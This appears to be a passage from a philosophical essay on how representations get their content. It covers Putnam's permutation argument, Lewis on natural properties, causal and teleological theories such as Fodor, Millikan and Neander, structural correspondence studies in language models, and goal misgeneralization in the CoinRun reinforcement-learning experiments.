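"Bess is a horse" was true because "horse" applied to Bess. Under the new interpretation, "Bess" stands for the teapot, and "horse" applies to the teapot and every horse except Bess, so the sentence is still true. "Bess is in the field" is also still true, because "is in" now holds between the teapot and the moon. In the same way, sentences that were false stay false. Adding "not" or "and" makes no difference, because the truth of the resulting sentence depends only on whether its parts are true. "Every" makes no difference either, because *p* covers every object.

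With ten things, each with its own name, there are 10! = 3,628,800 interpretations on which exactly the same sentences are true. If we reinterpret the language this way at every possible world, even sentences about what might have been keep their truth values. The argument also applies to thoughts, since we can reinterpret the concepts HORSE and BESS as easily as the words. The method that reduced eight matches to one doesn't help here, because adding "red is further from yellow than from blue" doesn't rule out any permutation. The permutation changes what "further" applies to as well as what the colour words name.

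The obvious objection is that "horse" applies to horses because horses, not teapots, cause people to use the word. Putnam replied that this is "just more theory", because the words in the sentence "Horses cause people to use the word 'horse'" can also be reinterpreted in a way that keeps the sentence true.

Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, replies that this confuses two requirements. If reference depends on causes, a correct interpretation must give "horse" an extension that actually has the right causal links to our use of the word. It is not enough for a sentence about causal links to come out true. Lewis admits that a sceptic can always ask how the words in this reply get their reference, and that the defender can never win such an exchange. The reply can still be correct, and it seems to be. But it saves determinate reference by appealing to actual causes, which are not relations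 among representations.

### Natural properties

Lewis prefers a different constraint. Most classes of things are arbitrary collections, like the class containing a teapot and every horse except one. A few, which he calls natural, have members that are objectively alike. Naturalness comes in degrees. Lewis thinks silver things form a more natural class than metal things, and metal things a more natural class than green things. On his view, the correct interpretation of a language is the one that best balances making what its speakers say true with giving their words natural referents. The permuted interpretation makes just as many sentences true but gives words much less natural referents.

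The most natural properties are probably those of fundamental physics, such as mass and charge, yet people talked about cats and sticks long before they had words for charge. Lewis answers that an interpretation only has to do best overall. Defining "cat" in terms of fundamental physics would take a long chain of definitions, but defining an arbitrary class would take a far longer one.

This also answers Newman, because similarity in colour is a more natural relation than a list of pairs involving a spoon and a lake. But it requires a substantial claim about the world. Van Fraassen, in an article also called *Putnam's Paradox*, describes Lewis's position as "anti-nominalism", because Lewis holds that classes are real and that some are natural and others arbitrary. Putnam called such talk "spooky". Lewis responded that physicists already claim to discover which properties are special, so anyone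 who takes physics at face value should accept the distinction. It is less clear that Lewis himself accepted naturalness as his account of language. *Lewis on magnetism* points out that almost everywhere else he held that conventions of use determine how to interpret a language.

Even if we accept natural properties, they rule out only the stranger interpretations. H2O and XYZ are both chemical compounds, so naturalness gives no obvious reason to prefer one as the referent of Oscar's "water". Lewis mentions a similar problem from Quine, about whether a word applies to rabbits or to attached rabbit parts. He thinks the parts may be only slightly less natural than the rabbits, if at all.

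Naturalness is also a fact about the things represented, so it doesn't support the idea that a system's internal relations are enough to fix reference. Lewis would agree, since he says that what we think does not settle what we refer to. His argument is compatible with the weaker claim that internal relations can determine reference if only natural relations in the world count as possible matches for them. Whether such a match exists is partly an empirical question.

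### Colours, maps and dictionaries

Some early evidence came from colour words. In 2021 Abdou and colleagues gave three language models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, prompts that mentioned colours such as violet, turquoise and olive. They compared the similarities among the resulting activations with the distances between the colours in CIELAB, a system that gives each colour three coordinates. Williams (2025) reports in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* that the correspondence was modest but statistically significant under two methods of analysis. Words for similar colours tended to produce similar activations, although the models had learned only from text.

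In 2023, Gurnee and Tegmark trained linear probes on the activations of Llama-2 and Pythia models, and could use them to predict where a place was and when an event happened. Along one direction, the activations for events were ordered by date. These models are now several generations old, but such studies first made it plausible that text alone could teach a network something like a map.

Researchers train a probe for latitude on places whose latitude they already know. The square needed no such labels, because its shape determined the match. Engineers have applied the same idea to embeddings, the vectors that a model assigns to words or longer texts. The embeddings of English and Spanish words form two clouds of points. If the clouds have nearly the same irregular shape, we can rotate one onto the other and translate each English word as the nearest Spanish one. In 2017 Conneau and colleagues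 presented a method for translating words without paired examples, and in 2025 Jha and colleagues presented one for translating between the embeddings of different models, also without paired examples.

Li and colleagues conclude from work on bilingual dictionaries that structural similarity is enough to solve some problems about meaning. They are right about translation. If the method pairs "horse" with "caballo", it has correctly found two words with the same meaning. But it has only matched the words with each other, not with animals. The dictionary would be exactly the same if both words applied to Putnam's teapot and all the horses but Bess.

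Li and colleagues compared 14 language models from the BERT, GPT-2 and OPT families with brain scans of 8 people reading a Harry Potter text and 19 people listening to recorded stories. For the Harry Potter text, they fitted a mapping from scans to word vectors using about 950 examples, then tested it on words it had not seen. Out of 1,291 words, the right one was among the ten nearest to the predicted vector in up to about 25% of cases, compared with 0.8% for guessing and 6.4% for the older fastText vectors. Larger models matched the scans better.

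The result is hard to attribute to chance. However, the mapping needed paired examples, so structure alone did not determine the match. Something presumably makes a reader's brain state represent Harry Potter, but finding a similar structure in a model does not establish what that is or whether it applies to the model.

According to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, models converge on the structure of a single reality, which would explain why different models have similar structures. But it is unclear how much agreement to expect. Cowley and colleagues think that models should converge only on the arrangement of strongly related concepts, since a model can place unrelated concepts anywhere. They consider this close to what Gröger and colleagues found when they re-examined the hypothesis in 2026.

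Cowley and colleagues also found that two different subjects can share an arrangement. They compared words for warfare with words for argument, pairing "attack" with "criticise", "surrender" with "concede" and "weapon" with "evidence". The texts they used to find each vector avoided metaphors, so "attack" meant only an armed assault. The vectors for the two sets were still arranged similarly in Gemma-2-2b and in two larger models. They found the same when they compared words for food with words for ideas, and words for size with words for importance. But when they compared professions role by role, for example pairing doctor, patient and clinic with lawyer, client and law firm, only 2 of 10 comparisons in Gemma clearly beat chance.

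This result gives mixed support to the view that structure determines content. It shows that models encode subtle relations. But if the same arrangement of concepts suits both wars and arguments, it gives us less reason to say that the concepts are about wars. Appealing to naturalness helps little, because battles and disputes are both ordinary kinds of event. The similarity is only partial, though, so further relations could still distinguish the two subjects.

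### Measuring ambiguity

In *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks, Lässig (2025)* proposes to measure how far relations narrow down what a state represents.

A string of bits can be a picture or a piece of music, depending on the program that reads it, but the brain state of someone who sees a red square does not seem open to interpretation in this way. Lässig defines the ambiguity of a representation *R* as *H*(*I*|*R*), the uncertainty about its interpretation *I* that remains when we know *R*. If *n* interpretations are equally likely, this is log₂ *n* bits. The regular square, with eight matches, would have 3 bits of ambiguity. Two matches would give 1 bit, and a single match would give none.

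To test the idea, Lässig used small networks designed to recognize handwritten digits. Some had ordinary training, some had training with dropout, and some had no training. Dropout randomly switches off units during training, here a fifth of those in the middle layers, so that the network cannot rely on any one of them. Each network had ten output units, one for each digit, and each output unit had 50 incoming connections of different strengths. Lässig calculated how similar the ten sets of connections were, shuffled the units, and tried to work out from the similarities which unit stood for which digit.

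One method compared each shuffled network with the average of five networks whose units had known labels. It tried all 3,628,800 orders of the ten units and chose the one that best fitted that average. The other method trained a second network to identify a unit from the similarities. Guessing would be right 10% of the time.

| Training | Best fit to the reference | Second network |
|---|---|---|
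| With dropout | 100% | 75% |
| Ordinary | 38% | 25% |
| None | 12% | 10% |

As with the square, having more relations made errors less likely. With only two units, the first method did no better than chance, because two points have just one distance between them, and it stays the same when they are swapped. The method's advantage over chance grew steadily as Lässig added units. It also worked well when the reference came from networks with differently sized middle layers.

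These results show that networks trained on the same task can arrive at nearly the same irregular arrangement, but they are weaker evidence that the arrangement makes a unit represent a seven. The networks with ordinary training recognized digits almost as well as those with dropout, yet their units were much harder to identify. If relations among the units determined what they represent, we would have to say that a network can recognize sevens well while its unit for seven is only vaguely about sevens. It seems more plausible that the unit's content depends on something else, such as which images activate it.

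The reference networks also had labels. If someone had swapped the labels "3" and "7" on all five, the method would have found an equally good fit and labelled every unit for three as a unit for seven. Lässig replies that the method discovers structure already in the network, whereas a picture format imposes a convention. This is true of the arrangement, but the names of the digits still come from outside it.

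Lässig acknowledges that the experiments measure ambiguity only when we already know the context, such as the kind of network and its task. But the arrangement can also reveal some of that context. A classifier distinguished dropout networks trained on digits from those trained on pictures of clothing with 99.8% accuracy. Lässig suggests that a universal decoder might one day work out the whole context from structure. Such a decoder would presumably have to be trained on networks whose tasks and labels people already knew, so it would face the same objection.

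### Whether the system uses the correspondence

Another response to Newman is that a structure represents something only if the system containing the structure uses the correspondence between the two. The best-known example is a rat's place cells, neurons that are each most active when the rat is in a particular place. Cells for neighbouring places tend to excite each other, so the connections among the cells correspond to the layout of the rat's surroundings. On several models of how rats plan routes, the brain uses these connections to find a short way to a goal. If these models are right, the rat would choose worse routes when the correspondence was less accurate. An arbitrary correspondence between the cells and unrelated objects, such as spoons, would not help explain where the rat goes.

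Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that language models meet the structural condition on representation, and cite studies of colour and direction. Williams thinks a correspondence alone is not enough, because it could be a coincidence, or the activations might correspond to patterns in how people use colour words and match the colours only because those patterns do. In the second case, a model could exploit the patterns without representing colours.

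Williams therefore sets two conditions on a correspondence. The first is causal sensitivity, which means that later processing must respond to the internal relation. Slight differences in hue between neurons might happen to correspond to something in the world, but nothing in the brain responds to them. The second is success relevance, which means that the system must do better at its tasks because the correspondence is close. Distances in a frog's brain might match distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but this would not help the frog catch flies.

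There is some evidence that relations among a model's representations affect its processing. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found that when a model named Poland's capital, certain layers added a vector that changed the output from "Poland" to "Warsaw". Adding the same vector in other contexts changed "China" to "Beijing" and "Somalia" to "Mogadishu". In 37% of cases the intervention had no effect, and in many others it only made the right city more likely. Williams suggests, speculatively, that the model calculates the step from France to Paris and applies it to Poland. If so, its processing is sensitive to that relation between vectors, but not necessarily to every relation researchers have measured, such as overall distance.

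Success relevance is harder to establish, because we first have to decide what counts as success for a language model. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and that, for a while, hardly anyone hears about it. A model that still answers "Warsaw" has failed if its task is to name the capital, but has succeeded if its task is to predict what people write. Williams looks to the model's training to decide which task it has. Training a model to predict the next token rewards likely text, whether or not it is true. Later training on human ratings can reward answers for being true, so a model trained this way can have the task of getting the facts right.

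A model trained only on prediction could still represent the world. It might use the real relations between countries and capitals as a step towards predicting text, even when the text is wrong. To test this, Williams proposes that researchers alter the arrangement of a model's activations so that it corresponds more closely either to the real capitals or to the way the words occur together. The two can differ, since "Australia" may well occur more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra". If the model relies on the real relations, a closer match to those should improve its performance more than a closer match to the way the words occur together.

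An experiment by Chen and colleagues in 2023 comes close to this. They trained probes to read the latitude and longitude of cities from the activations of two models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. Then they pushed the activations for each city towards or away from its true coordinates and asked which country the city was in. Pushing the activations away made the answers much worse, and pushing them closer improved the answers slightly.

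Williams points out two gaps. First, both models had learned only to predict text, so by the argument about Kraków, their success should be measured by how probable their answers were, not whether they were true. Second, Chen and colleagues altered only the correspondence with real locations. Cities whose names often occur together in text may tend to be close together, so this change could also have disturbed what the models had learned about words. To rule this out, researchers would need to alter the correspondence with word patterns separately and compare the effects.

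## Causal and teleological theories of content

Suppose someone photographs Judy, who has an identical twin, Trudy. The picture looks just as much like Trudy, but it is a picture of Judy because Judy was in front of the camera. The philosopher Dennis Stampe discussed such a case in a 1977 article that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* treats as the start of the modern causal theories. On these theories, a mental representation is about something in the world because of a causal connection between them. The theories are meant to explain original intentionality, so they can appeal to causes, laws and natural selection, but not to what anyone means or intends.

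### The disjunction problem

A frog shoots out its tongue at small, dark things that move. Presumably some state of its visual system, *R*, triggers the tongue. On the simplest causal theory, *R* represents whatever causes it. Both flies and bees cause *R*, so the theory implies that *R* represents flies or bees, and that a frog that snaps at a bee has made no mistake. If the frog also snaps at a dangled pellet, *R* represents flies or bees or pellets. Every cause of *R* becomes part of its content, so the frog can never be wrong. Fodor gave this difficulty its usual name, the disjunction problem, in 1984.

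Even when no one makes a mistake, a concept can be triggered by something it does not represent. The question "What kind of animal is named Fido?" can make someone think of dogs, but DOG does not represent questions. Intermediate causes raise another problem. Light from the fly forms a pattern on the frog's retina, and the pattern causes *R*. A causal theory has to explain why *R* represents the fly and not the pattern. Philosophers call this the problem of distal content.

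Stampe suggested counting only the causes that operate under normal conditions. A tree adds one ring a year in normal weather, so twelve rings mean twelve years, even though a very bad summer might leave no ring. People usually mistake foxes for dogs in poor light or from far away, so this proposal seems to exclude foxes from what DOG represents. It is less successful at excluding bees from what the frog represents, because a frog may snap at bees in broad daylight. It also fails to exclude the pattern on the retina, which is among the causes even in good light.

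### Information during learning

In 1981, the American philosopher Fred Dretske proposed that a state represents what it carried information about while the creature was learning to use it. In his strict sense, a state carries the information that a fly is present only if the probability of a fly, given that state, is 1. Suppose a young frog learns to snap in a tank that contains flies but no bees. In the tank, P(fly | *R*) = 1, so *R* comes to represent flies. The pond also contains bees, so the probability there is below 1. When a bee causes *R* in the pond, the frog misrepresents the bee as a fly.

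But if a bee had got into the tank, it would have caused *R* too. Fodor objected that we could just as well say that the creature learned to respond to both flies and bees, so its response to the bee in the pond is correct. A trainer could insist that the lesson was about flies, but then the trainer's intentions would explain the content. Fodor also doubted that there is a principled point at which learning ends. A simpler problem is that real frogs probably don't have to learn to snap at flies. If the response is inborn, there was no learning period to give *R* a content.

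### Asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own solution, first published in 1987, compares causal connections instead of periods of time. Foxes sometimes make people think of dogs, but only because dogs do. If dogs did not cause DOG, foxes would not cause it either. Dogs, however, would still cause DOG if people learned never to confuse them with foxes. Applied to the frog, the theory implies that *R* represents flies if:

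1. It is a law that flies cause *R*.
2. Anything else that causes *R* does so only because flies do, while flies would still cause *R* even if the other thing did not.
3. This dependence holds at a single time, and is not just a matter of how the connection arose.

The third condition deals with Pavlov's experiments. A bell makes a dog salivate only because food did so earlier, but salivating does not represent food.

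If bees cause *R* only because flies do, then *R* represents flies, and snapping at a bee is an error. But in a frog, the connection between bees and *R* probably doesn't depend on the connection between flies and *R* in this way. If flies turned white, the frog might well ignore them and go on snapping at bees. If we instead changed the frog's eyes so that small dark shapes had no effect, it would stop snapping at both. So neither connection is more basic, and both depend on the frog's response to small, dark, moving things, which in turn depends on patterns on its retina.

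The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar difficulty about dogs. If dogs always produced the same pattern on the retina, DOG would represent that pattern. But they produce many patterns and sounds, and any one of these could stop causing DOG without affecting the others. There is no basic connection on which all the others depend, so DOG has no content.

Adams and Aizawa pointed out in 1994 that an electrode in the brain could presumably cause DOG whether or not dogs did. They also discussed things that people cannot distinguish. Before chemists could tell jadeite from nephrite, the two minerals affected people in the same way, so any change that stopped one from causing JADE would have stopped the other too. Each mineral's connection to JADE depended on the other's, so neither was basic. The same is true of H2O and XYZ, which makes it hard for Fodor to say that Oscar's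 WATER represents only H2O.

Fodor also has to explain why such a dependence would exist. If DOG already represents dogs, and people mistake foxes for dogs, it makes sense that foxes cause DOG only because dogs do. But this explanation is circular, because Fodor needed the dependence to explain why DOG represents dogs. If we describe DOG only as an event in the brain, it is unclear why foxes' causing it should depend on dogs' causing it.

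### Functions and the frog's food

Teleological theories of content, also called teleosemantics, use biological functions to explain how a representation can be wrong. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped animals to survive, so pumping is its function. A damaged heart that cannot pump still has this function but fails to perform it. On most of these theories, a thing's function is roughly an effect for which natural selection, or a similar process such as learning, favoured things of its type. A state whose function is to indicate flies can fail to do so, and the failure is a misrepresentation.

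Dretske adopted this idea in 1986 but found a difficulty. Certain sea bacteria cannot live in oxygen-rich water. Tiny magnets inside them draw them towards magnetic north, which leads them down into sediment with little oxygen. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up into water that kills them. This looks like a natural case of error, and it is one if the magnets' function is to indicate where there is little oxygen, but not if it is to indicate the local direction of magnetic north. The bacteria found the sediment by following the magnetic field, so their history seems to support both descriptions of the magnets' function.

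The philosopher Ruth Millikan defines a representation's content in terms of the systems that use it, which she calls its consumers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) explains that, in her theory, the content is the condition that must hold for the consumer to perform its function in the normal way. The normal way is the one that explains why such consumers survived and spread, even if it is not the most frequent.

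In the frog, the consumer of *R* is the prey-catching mechanism, whose function is to provide food. This mechanism fed the frog's ancestors only when there was food where they snapped, so *R* means that there is frog food at that place and time. Snapping at a pellet is therefore an error, but snapping at a bee is not if bees nourish frogs.

Millikan's theory does not require representations to be reliable. Beavers slap the water with their tails to warn of danger, and other beavers dive. The slap can mean danger even if many slaps are false alarms, provided that danger was present often enough for diving to benefit the beavers that dived.

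Critics object that this makes contents too detailed. Eating an infected fly can kill a frog, and so can snapping when a crow is nearby. The frog's successful ancestors therefore needed healthy food and no crow, and *R* would have to mean all of this. Millikan replies that *R* could have such a specific content only if something that reached the frog's eyes carried information about infections and crows. This reply may work for the crow, but it works less well for infection. A frog cannot see whether a fly is nourishing either. It relies on small, dark, moving things often being food, and if most flies were healthy, their appearance was nearly as good a sign of healthy food as of food.

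The philosopher Karen Neander starts with the system that produces the representation. On her theory, *R* represents whatever the visual system has the function of responding to by producing *R*. Frogs' eyes have never responded to nutritional value, so natural selection cannot have favoured them for doing so. They respond to size, darkness and movement, so *R* represents something small, dark and moving. Neander adds a condition that excludes the pattern on the retina, because selection favoured responding to that pattern as a means of responding to the object, not the other way round.

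The proposals about *R* differ in what they count as a mistake. The table assumes that bees nourish frogs and that the pellet is small, dark and moving:

| What *R* represents | Fly | Bee | Pellet | Human hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flies | correct | error | error | error |
| Flies or bees | correct | correct | error | error |
| Frog food | correct | correct | error | error |
| Small, dark, moving things | correct | correct | correct | error |

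Frogs with certain kinds of brain damage do try to catch an experimenter's hand, so Neander's theory allows for some errors. But it also implies that a frog with a stomach full of pellets has made no mistake, which is harder to accept. Neander can say that the frog's visual system worked perfectly and the problem lay in its surroundings. She also thinks her answer fits vision science, according to which the brain represents a thing's visible features before anything deeper.

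Ganson has raised a more difficult case. To estimate an object's distance, the visual system sometimes uses cues that correlate with distance but are not caused by it. It still seems to represent distance when it does this, but Neander's theory includes a property in a representation's content only if the property helps cause the representation.

### The kimus

In 1992, the philosopher Paul Pietroski invented creatures called kimus to test such theories. Kimus are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a mechanism that produces a brain state, *B*, in response to red. These kimus enjoy being in *B*, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to look at the rising sun or some red flowers. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only because the climbers escape them. Kimus today may never have seen a snorf and might not recognize one.

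Pietroski thinks it is obvious that *B* represents red. Neander's theory gives the same result, because the mechanism responds to red and not to the absence of snorf. But Millikan's theory implies that *B* means there are fewer snorf in a certain direction, because that is what made climbing useful. Millikan accepts this result and argues that a representation need not be about the property that causes it, since otherwise a tortoise could never represent something as food.

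Suppose someone plants a red flag among a crowd of snorf. The kimus will hurry toward the snorf, which is easy to understand if they want to see something red. If *B* is about snorf, the kimus are badly mistaken about animals right in front of them. The philosopher Carolyn Price defends Millikan by saying that avoiding snorf is a better reason to climb a hill than seeing red. But a desire need not be for whatever made it spread. People can want sex without wanting children, even though the desire for sex spread partly because it led to children.

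The kimus therefore count against Millikan's theory, at least for perception. Neander's theory applies only to perception, while Millikan's also covers other thoughts. Tomorrow has never caused anyone to think of it, so the concept TOMORROW, at least, needs a different explanation.

### Shea's theory

In a 2018 book, the philosopher Nicholas Shea combined a system's history with the ways in which its internal states match the world. On his theory, systems that represent things typically have three features:

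- They produce some outcome robustly, meaning in response to different inputs and under different conditions.
- Natural selection, learning or the outcome's contribution to the system's own survival has stabilized the outcome, so that the system goes on producing it.
- They produce it by exploiting a relation between their internal states and their surroundings. This can be a correlation, or a structural correspondence like the one between a rat's place cells and the places around it.

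Roughly, a state represents the condition whose relation to that state helps explain how the system succeeded. The arbitrary correspondences Newman described do not help explain any success, so they give a system no content.

For the frog, the stabilized outcome is presumably a meal, and the correlation between *R* and food helps explain how the frog gets one. Shea's theory therefore seems to agree with Millikan's about *R*, and it may also make contents too detailed.

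Critics have also objected that Shea's conditions for representing are too easy to meet. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes does not produce this outcome robustly. If it also closes them when the light changes, it barely meets the robustness condition. It would be odd if this added response to light helped make the plant something that represents its surroundings. Shea could reply that representation comes in simple forms, but then calling something a representation tells us less about how it works.

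### Swampman

In 1987 the American philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that an accident in a swamp produces an exact physical duplicate of him, called Swampman. Davidson's friends notice no difference. But Swampman has no ancestors and has never learned anything, so on Millikan's and Neander's theories his states have no functions and therefore no content. On these theories, he has no belief about the weather even when he says that it is raining. Fodor's theory avoids this result because asymmetric dependence does not require a history.

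Part of this result is easy to accept. Swampman cannot remember Davidson's childhood, and if Putnam is right about Twin Earth, a newly formed duplicate may not be able to think about water the way Davidson does. It is harder to believe that Swampman represents nothing at all. If he has the same sensations as Davidson, a ripe tomato presumably looks red to him, and that experience seems to have content. Dretske avoided this objection by denying that Swampman would have conscious sensations. Neander allowed that he might have them without having genuine intentional states.

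Millikan and Neander reply with Kripke's point that people could imagine water without H2O even though this is impossible. In the same way, we may imagine that Swampman has beliefs because we don't realize that having a history is part of what a belief is. Some biological categories do depend on history. For example, an animal cannot be another's offspring just by resembling it. The reply is coherent, but it assumes that we have other good reasons to treat belief as a historical category.

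The British philosopher David Papineau instead accepts that Swampman might have beliefs, but takes teleosemantics to be a claim about what beliefs are in the actual world, where there are no swampmen. However, if a creature without a history could have beliefs, having a history does not seem to be what makes a state a belief.

Landau and Keren report that Shea thinks Swampman's states would have no settled content at first, but could acquire it as he interacted with his surroundings and learned from success and failure. This makes the result less strange, but Swampman would still talk as sensibly in his first minute as he would a month later, even though only the later talk would clearly express beliefs. On Shea's view, artificial systems with a history of training could also have content.

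### Properties that occur together

Suppose that in some pond all flies, and only flies, are small, dark and moving. Fodor argued that snapping at small, dark, moving things would then help frogs just as much as snapping at flies. Natural selection favors the same snaps under either description, so it cannot determine which description gives the content of *R*.

An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the standard reply that selection can distinguish two properties that always occur together if they have different effects, as the heart's pumping and thumping do. Having a heart and having a kidney have different effects, so a predator could evolve to detect heartbeats without evolving to detect kidneys. If being triangular and being trilateral have exactly the same effects, they may be a single property, in which case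 selection has nothing to distinguish.

This reply works less well when both properties helped a trait spread. Neander illustrates the problem with antelopes whose haemoglobin changed shape. The antelopes took up more oxygen, so they could move to higher ground, find richer pasture and have more young. Each step helped the new haemoglobin spread, so each could be its function. Likewise, frogs survived because they detected small, dark, moving things and because eating them provided nourishment. Although the history includes both steps, Neander's theory selects the earlier one and Millikan's the later one.

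Nicholas Agar combines the two, so that *R* represents small, dark, moving food. Bergman thinks that the content of *R* is indeterminate but that this is no worse than ordinary vagueness. That is plausible for frogs, since little depends on which answer we give. It would be less acceptable for a person, who can wonder whether a small, dark, moving thing is food. (Researchers can test a similar question in neural networks, by separating properties that coincided during training.)

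Causal and teleological theories cannot distinguish the concepts WATER and H2O by what they refer to. The water that wets the pupil's hands is the H2O described in her chemistry book, and it has the same effects however she thinks of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, teleological theories usually aim to explain what a representation refers to, not how a thinker thinks of it. So even a successful teleological theory would not explain why the pupil doubts that H2O is wet.

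### The qua problem

These difficulties also affect the account of how words like "water" get their reference. Suppose a woman points to a glass of water and introduces the word "water" for what is in it. The stuff in the glass is water, but it is also a liquid, a drink and a compound of hydrogen. She is in causal contact with all of these at once, so that contact does not seem to explain why the word applies to water and not to every liquid. Philosophers call this the qua problem, because the question is whether she names the sample *qua* water, meaning as water, or *qua* liquid.

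On Putnam's account, the word "water" applies to whatever is the same liquid as the sample. This excludes milk, but only if the woman already thinks of the sample as a particular kind of liquid. Her concept LIQUID then helps to fix what "water" refers to, so a causal theorist has to explain what LIQUID applies to. If she acquired that concept from samples too, they were also material things and things that flow, and the theorist has to explain why LIQUID applies only to liquids. One could stop the regress by saying that some concepts get their content from their functional roles, but this would give up the idea that causes alone are enough to fix content.

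More samples would help. If the woman applies "water" to what comes out of the tap but not to milk or oil, she does not use it for all liquids. But her samples can't exclude properties they all share. They are all drinkable, or would be if clean, and this may be what explains why her concept has been useful. So on Millikan's theory, it is unclear why WATER should represent H2O rather than any clear liquid that quenches thirst, including XYZ.

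Millikan's account of learning suggests an answer. As the earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, people have inborn mechanisms for learning to recognize different sorts of things. One may have evolved for recognizing individual faces and another for species of animals. When a child meets a dog, the second mechanism gives her a concept of a species, even if she lacks the concept SPECIES. A similar mechanism for substances could give her a concept of water without requiring her to think of it as a kind of liquid. But this would work only if natural selection had favoured a mechanism for recognizing chemical substances rather than one for recognizing liquids that are good to drink, and the difference would rarely have mattered to our ancestors when they drank.

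## What a network feature represents when several properties fit the data

Nearly every sample of water that a child meets is both H2O and good to drink, and nobody can repeat her childhood with the two properties separated. Researchers can do something close to this with a neural network, because they know which examples they trained it on and can make new ones that have only one of two properties that occurred together in training.

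### Cows and grass

Suppose engineers train a network to detect cows, using 1,000 pictures. Half show a cow standing on grass, and the other half show things such as cars and kitchens, with no cow or grass. For each picture, the network computes a probability that the right answer is "yes". Its loss on a picture is −ln *q*, where *q* is the probability it assigned to the correct answer, so a confident correct answer has a loss near zero.

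A network that responds only to cows might give 0.99 to each of the first 500 pictures and 0.01 to each of the others. Then *q* is always 0.99, and the average loss is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01. A network that responds only to grass could give the same numbers to the same pictures, so its loss would be the same. Training adjusts a network's connections to reduce its loss, but the loss on these pictures does not distinguish between the two solutions. Which one the network learns depends on its design, its starting state and which pattern is easier to learn. A green background is probably easier to learn than the shape of a cow.

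Two further rules fit the pictures as well. A picture may or may not contain a cow and may or may not contain grass, which makes four combinations. Training covers only two of them, so there are 2 × 2 = 4 ways to answer on the rest:

| Test picture | Cow | Grass | Cow and grass | Cow or grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Cow on a beach | yes | no | no | yes |
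| Empty meadow | no | yes | no | yes |
| Kitchen | no | no | no | no |

A test set with all four kinds of picture separates the four rules. If the network answers "yes" to the cow on grass and the empty meadow, and "no" to the other two, it is applying the grass rule. The engineers may need more pictures to check whether the network distinguishes grass from green carpet, but they know how to test this.

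The test does not show which of these answers are errors. When the network answers "yes" to the empty meadow, its internal state may represent cows and be wrong, or represent grass and be right. This is the disjunction problem again. More pictures would not solve it, because they would only add to the list of things that trigger the state.

The fact that the engineers labelled the pictures for cows doesn't show that the state is supposed to represent cows. The labels are only ones and zeros, so if a botanist had labelled the same pictures for grass, the training file and the resulting network would have been identical. The engineers' purpose gives the network's answers a derived meaning, as a mapmaker's purpose does for a blue line, but it doesn't change the network itself.

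Quigley and Maynard (2026) point out in *A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims* that two evaluators can give the same system different scores by comparing its symbols with different declared standards. If there are equal numbers of the four kinds of picture, the network that follows the grass rule scores 50% by the engineers' standard and 100% by the botanist's. Quigley and Maynard accept that agreement with a standard may show only that the system conforms to the analyst's assignment, not that the assignment captures the system's own content.

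Theories that appeal to a system's history don't easily settle the matter either. On a theory like Neander's, the state represents what the network learned to respond to, which is grass, so the answer about the meadow is correct. On Millikan's theory, what the state represents depends on what had to be true for the answer to succeed. During training, "yes" succeeded when the label was 1, and that label occurred with both cows and grass.

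### The agent that ran past the coin

The best-known experiment of this kind uses a video game, CoinRun. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the original version, in which a character starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles to reach a single coin at the far right. Touching the coin earns the only reward. The player is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens whatever behaviour leads to reward.

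Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then tested it on levels where the coin was in a random place. The agent still avoided enemies and obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. During training, "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" had led to the same behaviour, just as the cow and grass rules gave the same answers.

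The agent often touched the coin anyway, because the coin could lie on its path. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, against 55.50% for a baseline agent. It may have done slightly better only because it was better at staying alive. The success rate alone would therefore have been misleading, so the researchers had to watch where the agent went after it passed the coin.

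Breaking the correlation during training changes the result. Langosco and colleagues greatly improved the agent's performance by placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes an agent that was trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level and later found coins anywhere in the level. But a little variation is not always enough. When the same researchers trained an agent to find cheese in a maze, they varied the cheese's position within a region in the upper right corner, and the agent kept heading for the corner until that region was quite large.

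More recent work has found the same pattern in other settings. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) scores agents on the true goal and on a proxy goal that was not used in training. On levels where the two goals differ, the agents that did badly on the true goal could still pursue the proxy. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes agents that solve mathematics problems and can call a search tool. In training, a cue in the prompt was correlated with one kind of task. When the correlation was perfect, the agents searched on 23.4% of problems from one set if the cue was present and on 1.7% if it was absent. The effect was substantial at correlations of 80% or more and largely disappeared below that. A 2% rate of exceptions made a great difference in CoinRun, but here the shortcut survived a much higher rate. An extra reward for using the tool only when it was needed almost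 eliminated the cue's effect.

The CoinRun agent may have misrepresented the coin, meaning that a state inside it stood for the coin but became active at the end wall, so that the agent mistook the wall for the coin. It may instead have represented the end of the level correctly and gone there. Or it may have learned to move right without representing any destination.

Langosco and colleagues examined the agent's actor, which chose moves, and its critic, which estimated how much reward would follow from a given position. Over 950 images, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The critic therefore seems to have tracked the end of the level. But when the researchers made the end wall permeable, the actor moved the agent through it and continued right all 114 times it got there, even though the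 critic gave its highest value to positions just before the wall.

These results count against the idea that the agent mistook the wall for the coin, since we would then expect it to stop at the wall or turn back. The results best fit the third possibility for the actor and the second for the critic. An agent can also fail to pursue something without being wrong about it. A person who walks past a church to the pub has not mistaken the pub for the church. Similarly, the agent could have represented the coin accurately without this affecting where it went.

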